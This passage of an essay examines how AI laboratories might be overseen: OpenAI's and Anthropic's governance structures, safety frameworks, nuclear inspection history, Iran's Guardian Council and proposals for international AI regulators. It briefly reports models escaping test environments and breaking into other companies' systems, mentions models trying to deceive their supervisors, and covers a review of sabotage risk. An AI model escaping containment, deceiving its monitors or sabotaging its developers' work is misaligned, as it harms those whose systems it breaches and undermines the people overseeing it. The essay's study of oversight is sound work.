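A less structural explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. It gave the public one vague sentence, had no lasting successor ready and surprised its main partner. If it had published a documented account of serious misconduct, some of those 700 people might not have signed. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that trust had broken down, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board. Since this happened only once, nobody can say how much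 difference better preparation would have made, but respected outsiders with a similar power would need a successor and a public explanation ready before they used it.

In October 2025, OpenAI's operating company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation controls the company regardless of the size of its stake, because it has a special right to appoint and remove all of the directors.

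The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have contested the change, obtained conditions before it went ahead. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

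To loosen the Foundation's control, OpenAI would probably have to deal with the attorneys general again. The weak point in that control is that nearly everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. Directors who approve a risky plan for the company are unlikely to dismiss themselves for it when they act for the Foundation. The new structure also doesn't prevent staff from leaving, as they threatened to do in 2023.

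### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI and chose a different design. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status gives the board legal latitude to weigh the public benefit against profit. Because the board is not required to put safety first, much depends on who the directors are. In 2023 Anthropic created a trust to choose most of them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the aim is to commit the company to safety while still letting investors make money.

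The arrangement is now much easier to examine because Anthropic published its prospectus, the disclosure document for a sale of shares, on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

#### The trustees

The trust is supposed to have five members, and it had four when Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported its newest appointment on 21 October. They are:

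- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating

These four trustees are distinguished, but they are known mainly for their expertise and the offices they have held, so they are not quite moral figures. Bernanke's Nobel Prize, for example, is for research on banks. According to The Financial Express's summary, Anthropic says in its revised prospectus that trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four made their name in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did, but he left in 2024 for a government post.

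CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, the company they oversee. Trustees hold no equity, according to Anthropic (2026), so Bernanke did not gain from the rise in the share price on the first day of trading. The founders' combined stake, by contrast, was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), although they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

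A rule against owning shares does not prevent the conflict of interest that a possible job offer creates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. On 4 August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief* (2026) reported that he was joining Anthropic's management. His seat was the one still empty in October. I know of no evidence that he went easy on the company while overseeing it. But every later trustee knows that Anthropic may hire a trustee it likes, and a trustee hoping for an offer has a reason to be agreeable.

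#### How the trust's power works

The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. If the trustees become convinced that a new model is too dangerous to release, they can advise Anthropic's leaders to wait. If the leaders refuse, the trustees can try to persuade the four directors they elected, or replace them. Those four could then outvote the other three and block the release, or appoint a new chief executive.

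The trustees cannot do any of this directly. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that this is still true under the prospectus. The trust therefore has to act through the directors it elects, who must also consider shareholders' interests and may disagree with the trustees.

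The trust's majority is four seats out of seven, so one defection is enough to lose a vote. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the trust has had this majority only since April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyzed the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, calls one of the four seats "trickier" than the others, and if the trust's hold on that seat is weaker, its majority is less secure.

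Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independence. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations. That makes the nominations committee less independent, but the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, are not Anthropic executives.

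#### The founders' share

The other three directors answer to a different electorate. Anthropic has five classes of shares, and most of them separate votes from money.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and many earlier investors | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
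| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

General matters include electing the three remaining directors. The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues, so the founders, who own only about a tenth of the company, decide these elections if they agree.

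Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't control it alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A holders' vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The arrangement has no fixed end date, but when fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share for nothing.

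The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of Anthropic's seven drafts, found that the first draft included a share for the trust but none for the founders. The addition left the trust's right to elect four directors unchanged, but it gave public shareholders much less say over the other three seats and over mergers.

Shareholders who wanted more profit and less caution might have tried to abolish the trust, and they would now need the founders' help to do it. But the founders, who are most able to protect the trust, are also the people it is supposed to check.

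#### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They could not do so by outvoting it in an ordinary election, because the founders' 50.1% does not apply to the four Class T seats. The founders, even voting together, could not remove any director the trust had elected.

The claim makes sense only if the founders and employees can change the trust's powers. Anthropic acknowledged from the beginning that shareholders might do this. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a study by the critic ailabwatch of the charter before the listing, quotes the company's description of "failsafe" provisions that let a large supermajority of shareholders make changes without the trustees' consent.

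Under Delaware law, shareholders normally cannot amend a charter unless the board proposes the amendment first. The trust elects most of the board, and the directors it elects could refuse to propose one. Founders and employees could therefore overrule the trust by vote only if the charter already has a failsafe that lets them bypass the board.

The accounts of the filing in Libnanews and The Financial Express are consistent with Mowshowitz's claim but don't confirm it. Employees' new Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters, and changing the trust's powers would be an obvious candidate for one of them. Libnanews also reports that the new Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment. But neither outlet states those conditions or lists the matters on which Class E holders can vote.

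A supermajority requirement would explain why the founders might need employees' votes. If changing the trust's powers took 75% of votes (an invented figure) and the Class F share carried its usual 50.1%, the founders would need another 24.9%, or about half of everyone else's votes. Public shareholders might refuse, but employees who admired the founders could supply a good part of it.

Founders and employees could also overrule the trust without a vote by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did, and no filing could rule this out. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and rivals would be glad to hire most of its researchers. If four directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the other founders objected, the trustees might control the board of a company that was rapidly losing its staff.

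#### The company's case and its critics

TIME reports that Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, spent the weekend of the 2023 OpenAI crisis telling worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. He had some reason to say so, because Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' interests, as OpenAI's did not have to, and the trust has to work through those directors. A sudden dismissal that wiped out investors would therefore be harder to defend.

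Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less certain. She told TheWrap that stability was a key aim but that she could see a crisis like OpenAI's happening at Anthropic too. Both views may be right, because the features that make a crisis less likely also make the trust slower to act.

Anthropic has given up some commercial opportunities, which it can cite as evidence that it will put safety ahead of money. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at cyberattacks, and it has not built image or video generators, partly to save computing power for research and safety. These decisions show that the company sometimes restrains itself, but they are not evidence that the trust restrains it, since the founders might have made the same decisions without trustees.

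The critics make opposing complaints. Some complain, according to Kahn, that the trust and the founders' share leave public shareholders with little say over the company's direction. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told buyers in the prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from theirs. The complaint is fair from someone who wants an ordinary investment, but buyers could read about this risk in advance, and a company that its shareholders could easily control would be a poor way to protect anyone else.

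The more serious complaint comes from people worried about AI safety, who think the trust may be too weak. The critic behind ailabwatch thought the older charter left most questions about the trust's power unanswered, but was mildly reassured to find nothing alarming in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, but doubts it is one for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support his doubt. A former central banker may be excellent at noticing reckless managers but unable to tell whether the tests of a new model were any good.

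No public disagreement between the trust and the founders has tested any of this. That could mean that the trustees are effective in private, that they are passive, or that the founders have so far given them little to object to.

### What the other laboratories have promised

Most developers have nothing comparable to the trust or the OpenAI Foundation. They publish safety frameworks, company policies for finding and managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

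They concluded that mechanisms for independent oversight were "largely absent". Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, in which a team inside the company checks whether managers follow the policy. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. It was often unclear who could veto a release. These are fairly modest forms of independence, since an internal auditor still works for the company.

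The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly, and a company could raise its score by writing better promises and then ignoring them. But if a document does not say who holds the veto, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone broke it. A company that adopted the best practices already found among the 12 companies would score 54% overall and 75% on risk governance, where the median is 20%.

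Several of the largest companies have since promised some of what was missing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

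A board committee could assign the veto that many frameworks left vague, and an external auditor could check whether anyone used it. However, the accord relies on none of the four legal devices, so each company can leave without anyone's consent, much as Google could end DeepMind's health panel. A company that left would lose some goodwill at the White House and among its staff, which may be enough to keep it in the accord while the promise is easy to keep.

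A legislature can make such promises harder to drop. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and vague wording makes it even less clear. The fine is also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

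## Councils and agencies with power over governments and companies

California can fine an AI laboratory because its courts can make the laboratory pay, but an international overseer has no such courts. It can inspect a data centre, forbid a training run or punish a violation only if governments give it the power, which they can usually withdraw. Governments have argued about how much power to give an international overseer since 1946, when they were debating control of the atomic bomb.

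### From the Baruch Plan to the atomic energy agency

Early in 1946, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on how the world might control atomic energy. He relied on five consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer. In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published that March, the consultants doubted that inspections alone would be enough. If every country could mine uranium and run large reactors, inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended to do with the material.

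The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. Inspectors could then treat any national uranium mine as a violation, whatever the government claimed the uranium was for. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. A government could seize the plants on its own territory, but other governments would see it happen and have perhaps a year to respond before it had a bomb.

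President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added swift punishment for violators, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs in stages, after the controls were working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He refused to give up the veto. The United States and its allies had a reliable majority at the UN, so the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in any authority that could inspect its industry and order its punishment. The Americans also had a reasonable objection to Gromyko's plan, since it required them to destroy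 their bombs in return for a promise.

In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Acheson thought Baruch's additions had made a Soviet refusal almost certain and gained nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war whether or not it had a veto. But Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and Stalin might have rejected a gentler plan too.

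The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has much less power. Countries kept their mines and reactors. The agency helps them use nuclear technology peacefully, and its inspectors check that nobody diverts material from civilian sites to weapons. They measure uranium and plutonium, compare the results with each government's records, and install cameras and seals. All this requires the government's consent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons consented to inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they were promised peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate disarmament.

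If inspectors find a violation, the agency's head informs its board of 35 governments. The board can stop the agency's own assistance and report the country to the Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions on everyone's behalf or authorise force, and its five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to restrict.

Inspection therefore deters cheating only if inspectors are likely to notice it and somebody is likely to act on what they find. Suppose a secret weapons programme is worth 10 to a government, and the government would lose 30 under sanctions. If the chance of detection is 50% and the chance of sanctions after detection is also 50%, the expected loss from cheating is 7.5, which is less than the gain. Better inspectors who catch 80% of cheats raise the expected loss to 12, which is more than the gain. But if the government has an ally with a veto,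 and the chance of sanctions drops to 10%, the expected loss is only 3 even if inspectors catch every cheat.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq's secret weapons programme exposed the first weakness. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency could in principle have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that right to search for hidden sites and had little information about where to look.

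After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September, Iraqi officials held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not return documents about the weapons programme. These inspectors found far more than their predecessors, but they had intelligence from foreign governments and the backing of the armies that had just defeated Iraq.

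In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access in peacetime. A country that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

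In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that their measurements did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium, and the agency asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council in 1993. The country expelled inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better access rules would not have changed this, because the government was willing to accept the consequences of defying them.

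Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. The International Atomic Energy Agency is part of the reason, but so are alliances, the expense of a weapons programme and the threat of attack.

### What AI has in common with uranium

| What helps nuclear inspectors | Whether AI shares it |
|---|---|
| A scarce material that few can produce | Partly. A few companies make the most advanced chips, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it |
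| Large, conspicuous plants | Partly. The biggest data centres are easy to find, but smaller ones can still run and modify models |
| An agreed unit of danger | No. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb |
| A visible difference between civilian and military use | Rarely. Power reactors mostly use uranium far below weapons grade, while one AI model can do both kinds of work |
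| A bargain that rewards those who accept inspection | Not yet |

Chips are the best candidate for something AI inspectors could track as nuclear inspectors track uranium. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications. The agreement would limit how much computation developers may use in training and enforce the limit by tracking chips. An inspector can count chips without deciding whether a model is dangerous. But researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation, so a safe limit would have to fall over time.

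Private companies build the most capable models, and most of these companies are in the United States or China, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the industry through domestic law. But each government would worry about being outvoted, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. If a council of nine moral figures could order a halt by vote, both governments would count how many members they could rely on. Truly neutral members might be the least welcome, because neither side could be sure of winning.

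### A council with a veto

In June 2025, after Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear sites, the Iranian parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The bill became law only after the Guardian Council, a body of religious and legal authorities, approved it. The council has binding power over a government, though its mandate is very different from the one that supporters of an AI council have in mind.

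Iran's Guardian Council has twelve members, who serve six-year terms. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Guardian Council*, the supreme leader appoints six theologians. Parliament elects the other six, who are jurists, from candidates nominated by the head of the judiciary, whom the leader also appoints.

Every bill passed by Iran's parliament goes to the Guardian Council, which has ten days to review it and may take ten more. If the council does not respond in time, the bill takes effect. All twelve members vote on whether a bill fits the constitution, but only the six theologians judge whether it fits Islamic law, according to the constitution's English text published by the Foundation for Iranian Studies. A majority of four theologians, all chosen by the Supreme Leader, can therefore block a law on religious grounds. If parliament insists on the bill, the dispute goes to the Expediency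 Council, whose members the Supreme Leader also appoints.

Much of the council's work is routine. In September 2026 its spokesman, Hadi Tahan Nazif, described several recent decisions, reported in Persian by Mehr News' *طحاننظیف*. The council had sent back a farming bill because it thought parliament should not have delegated it to a committee, and it had religious objections to parts of a health law. It had also approved a national plan for developing AI after objecting to earlier versions. So clerics and lawyers have already used a veto on AI policy, though they were reviewing a parliament's bill rather than a laboratory's model.

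The council's power over candidates matters more than its power over bills. Article 99 of the constitution, quoted in Iran Data Portal's *Interpretation of Article 99*, makes the council responsible for monitoring elections. In May 1991 the cleric who ran the council's election supervision asked it what this meant. According to Impact Iran, a coalition of human rights groups, the council answered that its supervision covered every stage, including the approval and rejection of candidates. The council had therefore extended its own power from monitoring elections to deciding who could stand in them.

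Iran's Guardian Council has made heavy use of its power to vet candidates. Before the 2004 parliamentary election it barred more than 2,000 candidates, including about 80 sitting members. In 2021 it approved seven of the 592 people who registered to run for president, and turnout fell below 50%. Reformers in parliament tried to curb its vetting in 2003, but their bill needed the council's approval, and the council rejected it.

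The Guardian Council's vetting also protects the supreme leader, who appoints half its members. An elected Assembly of Experts chooses and supervises the leader, but the council decides who may run for the assembly. In 2024 the council approved fewer than 150 of 510 applicants for the 88 seats. It rejected Hassan Rouhani, a former president who had sat in the assembly for more than 20 years. The assembly elected that year was in office when Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father as leader in March 2026.

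Defenders of the Guardian Council say that it does what constitutional courts do elsewhere. France's Constitutional Council reviews laws before they take effect, and political leaders appoint its members. Iranian voters approved the constitution in a 1979 referendum. If the state is supposed to follow Islamic law, somebody has to say what that law requires. Most countries also restrict who may stand for office. The council does not always get the result it wants. In 2024 it let the reformist Masoud Pezeshkian run for president, and he beat the conservatives.

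Critics reply that other countries' eligibility rules are usually narrow and a candidate can challenge a rejection in an independent court. The Guardian Council judges character and loyalty, and Impact Iran points out that Iran has no independent election commission. The critics' argument is stronger. Voters could choose Pezeshkian only because the council had approved his candidacy, although his victory shows that it does not control every result.

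On 29 November 2026 Iran's parliament voted to overhaul the intelligence ministry on Khamenei's orders, including by placing his representative inside it. The changes still need the Guardian Council's approval, according to The National's *Iran overhauls intelligence ministry on Mojtaba Khamenei's orders* (2026), so they will test how far the council restrains him. Approval alone would be weak evidence that the council defers to him, since a fully independent council might also find the changes lawful.

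The Iranian case doesn't show that clerics or moral figures always abuse a veto. Iran is an authoritarian state, and a council appointed by one powerful man would probably serve him even if its members were engineers. We can also learn almost nothing from the case about a council that only gives advice. But it does suggest that a mandate should not give a council the last word on what the mandate means, let it veto limits on its powers, or give it any part in choosing the people who appoint it. These rules matter even more when the standard is vague, and "safe for humanity" leaves at least as much room for interpretation as "compatible with Islam". The Iranian council's deadline is worth copying because it prevents the council from blocking a bill by ignoring it.

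### Who would say that a limit had been reached

Recent proposals for AI oversight differ greatly in how much power they would give the overseer. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models. Companies could begin adopting such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The authority would deal with risks to human existence and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

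An authority that could restrict AI deployment would have more power than the IAEA, which cannot forbid a country to build a reactor. It would be closer to the authority that Lilienthal's group proposed in 1946, and governments would have to give up more power to it than they did to the IAEA.

More than 400 people, including Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked for less in an open letter published on 13 October 2026. The letter followed a summer in which models had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that the signatories want an international body to standardise containment practices and record every failure, with the reports eventually made public. They also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside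 networks at first, under independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

The "regulator" in that headline would set standards and keep a register, but it could not order anyone to comply. Governments would have to make the standards compulsory. The signatories want a more formal regime because they think voluntary commitments are not enough. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a stronger body, a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models.

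Four days before the letter was published, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. But the Act cannot make an American or Chinese laboratory report a failure unconnected to the European market. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. He may be right, but engineering failures are a good reason to keep a register. Aviation authorities collect reports of faulty parts and near misses so that other airlines can avoid them.

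In 2023 Altman and Brockman wanted an authority with inspectors. On 30 November 2026 they proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

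Someone would have to judge whether a model had reached the limit and whether the safeguards were good enough to go past it. For the first judgment, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The logarithmic version is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

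Perplexity is appealing because it gives regulators a number, where they have had only lists of tests. But that number depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, they average 1.0 and 0.8 per token. A rule that stops models averaging below 0.9 would stop the second and let the first continue.

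OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure a few days before Altman and Brockman's post, admits several weaknesses, listed in Mint's *Explained*. Among them, laboratories use different test data, and letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity. The second weakness is serious. OpenAI's published scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have missed most of the progress in between. Mowshowitz still thinks all laboratories should publish their scores, which would help track progress within one company even if nobody could compare companies.

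The second judgement is harder to quantify. OpenAI says the first limit should depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. One laboratory may accept a monitor that catches 95% of a model's attempts to deceive its supervisors, while another may want 99.9%. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI conceding that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

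The laboratories could judge one another, but each would gain from delaying a rival, or might go easy on it in the hope of getting the same treatment in return. Government testers have more expertise than a council and less to gain than a competitor, but their access to models depends on politics. Until two days before the scientists' letter, the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, CNA reported.

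A council of moral figures would be a poor judge of perplexity or monitors. It might contribute more to the question of how much smarter than people society is comfortable with AI becoming, which Altman calls "very deep" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That is partly a moral question, and engineers have no special claim to answer it. But Altman wants society to decide, and a council could advise society without deciding for it.

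### Letting a legislature write the job description

On the day of Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Some American states had already taken steps toward such rules. Illinois requires independent audits of frontier developers, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits, and legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it in 2025.

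An auditor can be a private firm, so this route does not require a new government agency. The auditor's power comes from the law that requires the company to let it in. External auditors under the White House accord have no such law to rely on.

American financial auditing shows how much power a statute can give an oversight body. Accountants largely policed their own profession until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. The board is legally a private non-profit corporation, yet it can inspect audit firms, fine them and bar them from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, appoints the board's five members, approves its rules and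 can overturn its penalties.

A private group with the same five members and no statute could do very little of this. Audit firms could refuse to open their files, or open them only if the group kept the contents secret. The group would have to invent its own standards, and a firm it criticised could ask who had appointed it. The statute sets out who appoints the board and lets the firm appeal. It also gives the board a definite task, so outsiders can tell when it is failing.

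The board has not made auditing reliable. In 2023 its inspectors found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They choose riskier audits to review, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, the deficiencies they found suggest that AI auditors would also need someone to check their work.

A legislature could give a council of moral figures a similar task. It might let the council see a laboratory's safety tests and publish a finding on whether the laboratory had kept its promises, and leave any penalty to a court. The law would give the council some of the democratic consent it otherwise lacks, but would also make it less independent. A legislature under pressure from the industry could narrow the council's task, and Congress could override a state law.

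An auditor's task may also be too narrow from the start, because the company being audited often writes the standard. A laboratory that promises to run three weak tests before releasing a model, and runs all three, should pass its audit. A council can say that the tests were weak, unless the legislature has limited it to checking whether the laboratory ran them.

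## Whether the overseers could know enough and act in time

A council can object to a weak laboratory test only if one of its members or staff can recognise that the test is weak. Suppose a laboratory has built a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, which could help hospitals repair their systems or help criminals break into them. The laboratory's engineers have the model attack a copy of a hospital network 200 times, and it gets in six times (3%). The laboratory's policy is to withhold any model that succeeds more than 5% of the time, so it plans to release this one next month. It asks a council of nine, including a retired bishop, for a judgement.

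By the time the 3% reaches the bishop, other people have made several decisions that she did not see.

| Step | What the council needs | Who would supply it | What the laboratory could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | A list of ways the model might do harm | Safety staff and outside researchers | Risks that it would rather not test |
| Testing | Results, with the conditions of each test | The laboratory, or evaluators it admits | Tests that went badly or that it ran half-heartedly |
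| Interpreting | What the results imply about real use | The authors of the safety report, and reviewers | Disagreement among its own staff |
| Adding safeguards | Evidence that filters and monitors work | The engineers who built them, and people paid to attack them | Attacks that succeeded |
| Deciding | The benefits of release and the cost of delay | Managers and customers | Commercial reasons for the date |
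| Watching afterwards | Reports of misuse and failure | The company's own records | Incidents that it classed as minor |

At almost every step, the council would depend mainly on the laboratory for information, and the laboratory could mislead it without lying, by leaving things out. Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside reviewers see more than the public does. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR received an unredacted copy, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But Anthropic supplied all of this private evidence,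 so METR also depended on the company to know what to ask for.

### Facts for the specialists, values for the council

Defenders of a council can reasonably answer that a bishop on the council need not understand computer networks, because specialists would establish how likely a harm is and the council would judge whether that risk is acceptable. Courts already work this way when an engineer tells the jury how fast a car was going and the jury decides whether the driver was reckless.

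The 3% figure shows why this division is hard to maintain. A criminal who can attack a hospital only once will get in 3% of the time, but one who can try 100 times will get in at least once 95% of the time if each attempt is independent. Engineers who report only the 3% figure have decided which criminal the council should worry about, though they may think they have only chosen a convenient unit.

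Applying the 5% threshold also requires a moral judgement. Six successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 6.4%. The model passes if the laboratory compares its best estimate, 3%, with the threshold, and fails if it uses the top of the range. Whoever picks the rule decides whether hospital patients or the laboratory should bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

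The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, since they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. The engineers could follow Jeffrey's advice by giving the council the whole range, with a separate figure for each kind of criminal, which would be much better than just reporting "passed". But they would still have to choose what to test, and if they tested only hospital networks, they would have no probability to report about waterworks.

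Laws can hide the same kind of choice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how European standards bodies turn words in the EU's AI Act, such as "fairness" and "human oversight", into technical specifications. Elected politicians debated these words, but engineers largely decide what the words require in practice. Rost calls the result regulatory opacity and thinks a more open standards process would restore some of the lost democratic input.

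Specialists also disagree about the facts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and wording of a survey about use of the model. It did not claim that Anthropic's conclusion was false. A council that received both documents would have to decide whose specialists to believe, which is the kind of question the division of labour was supposed to spare it.

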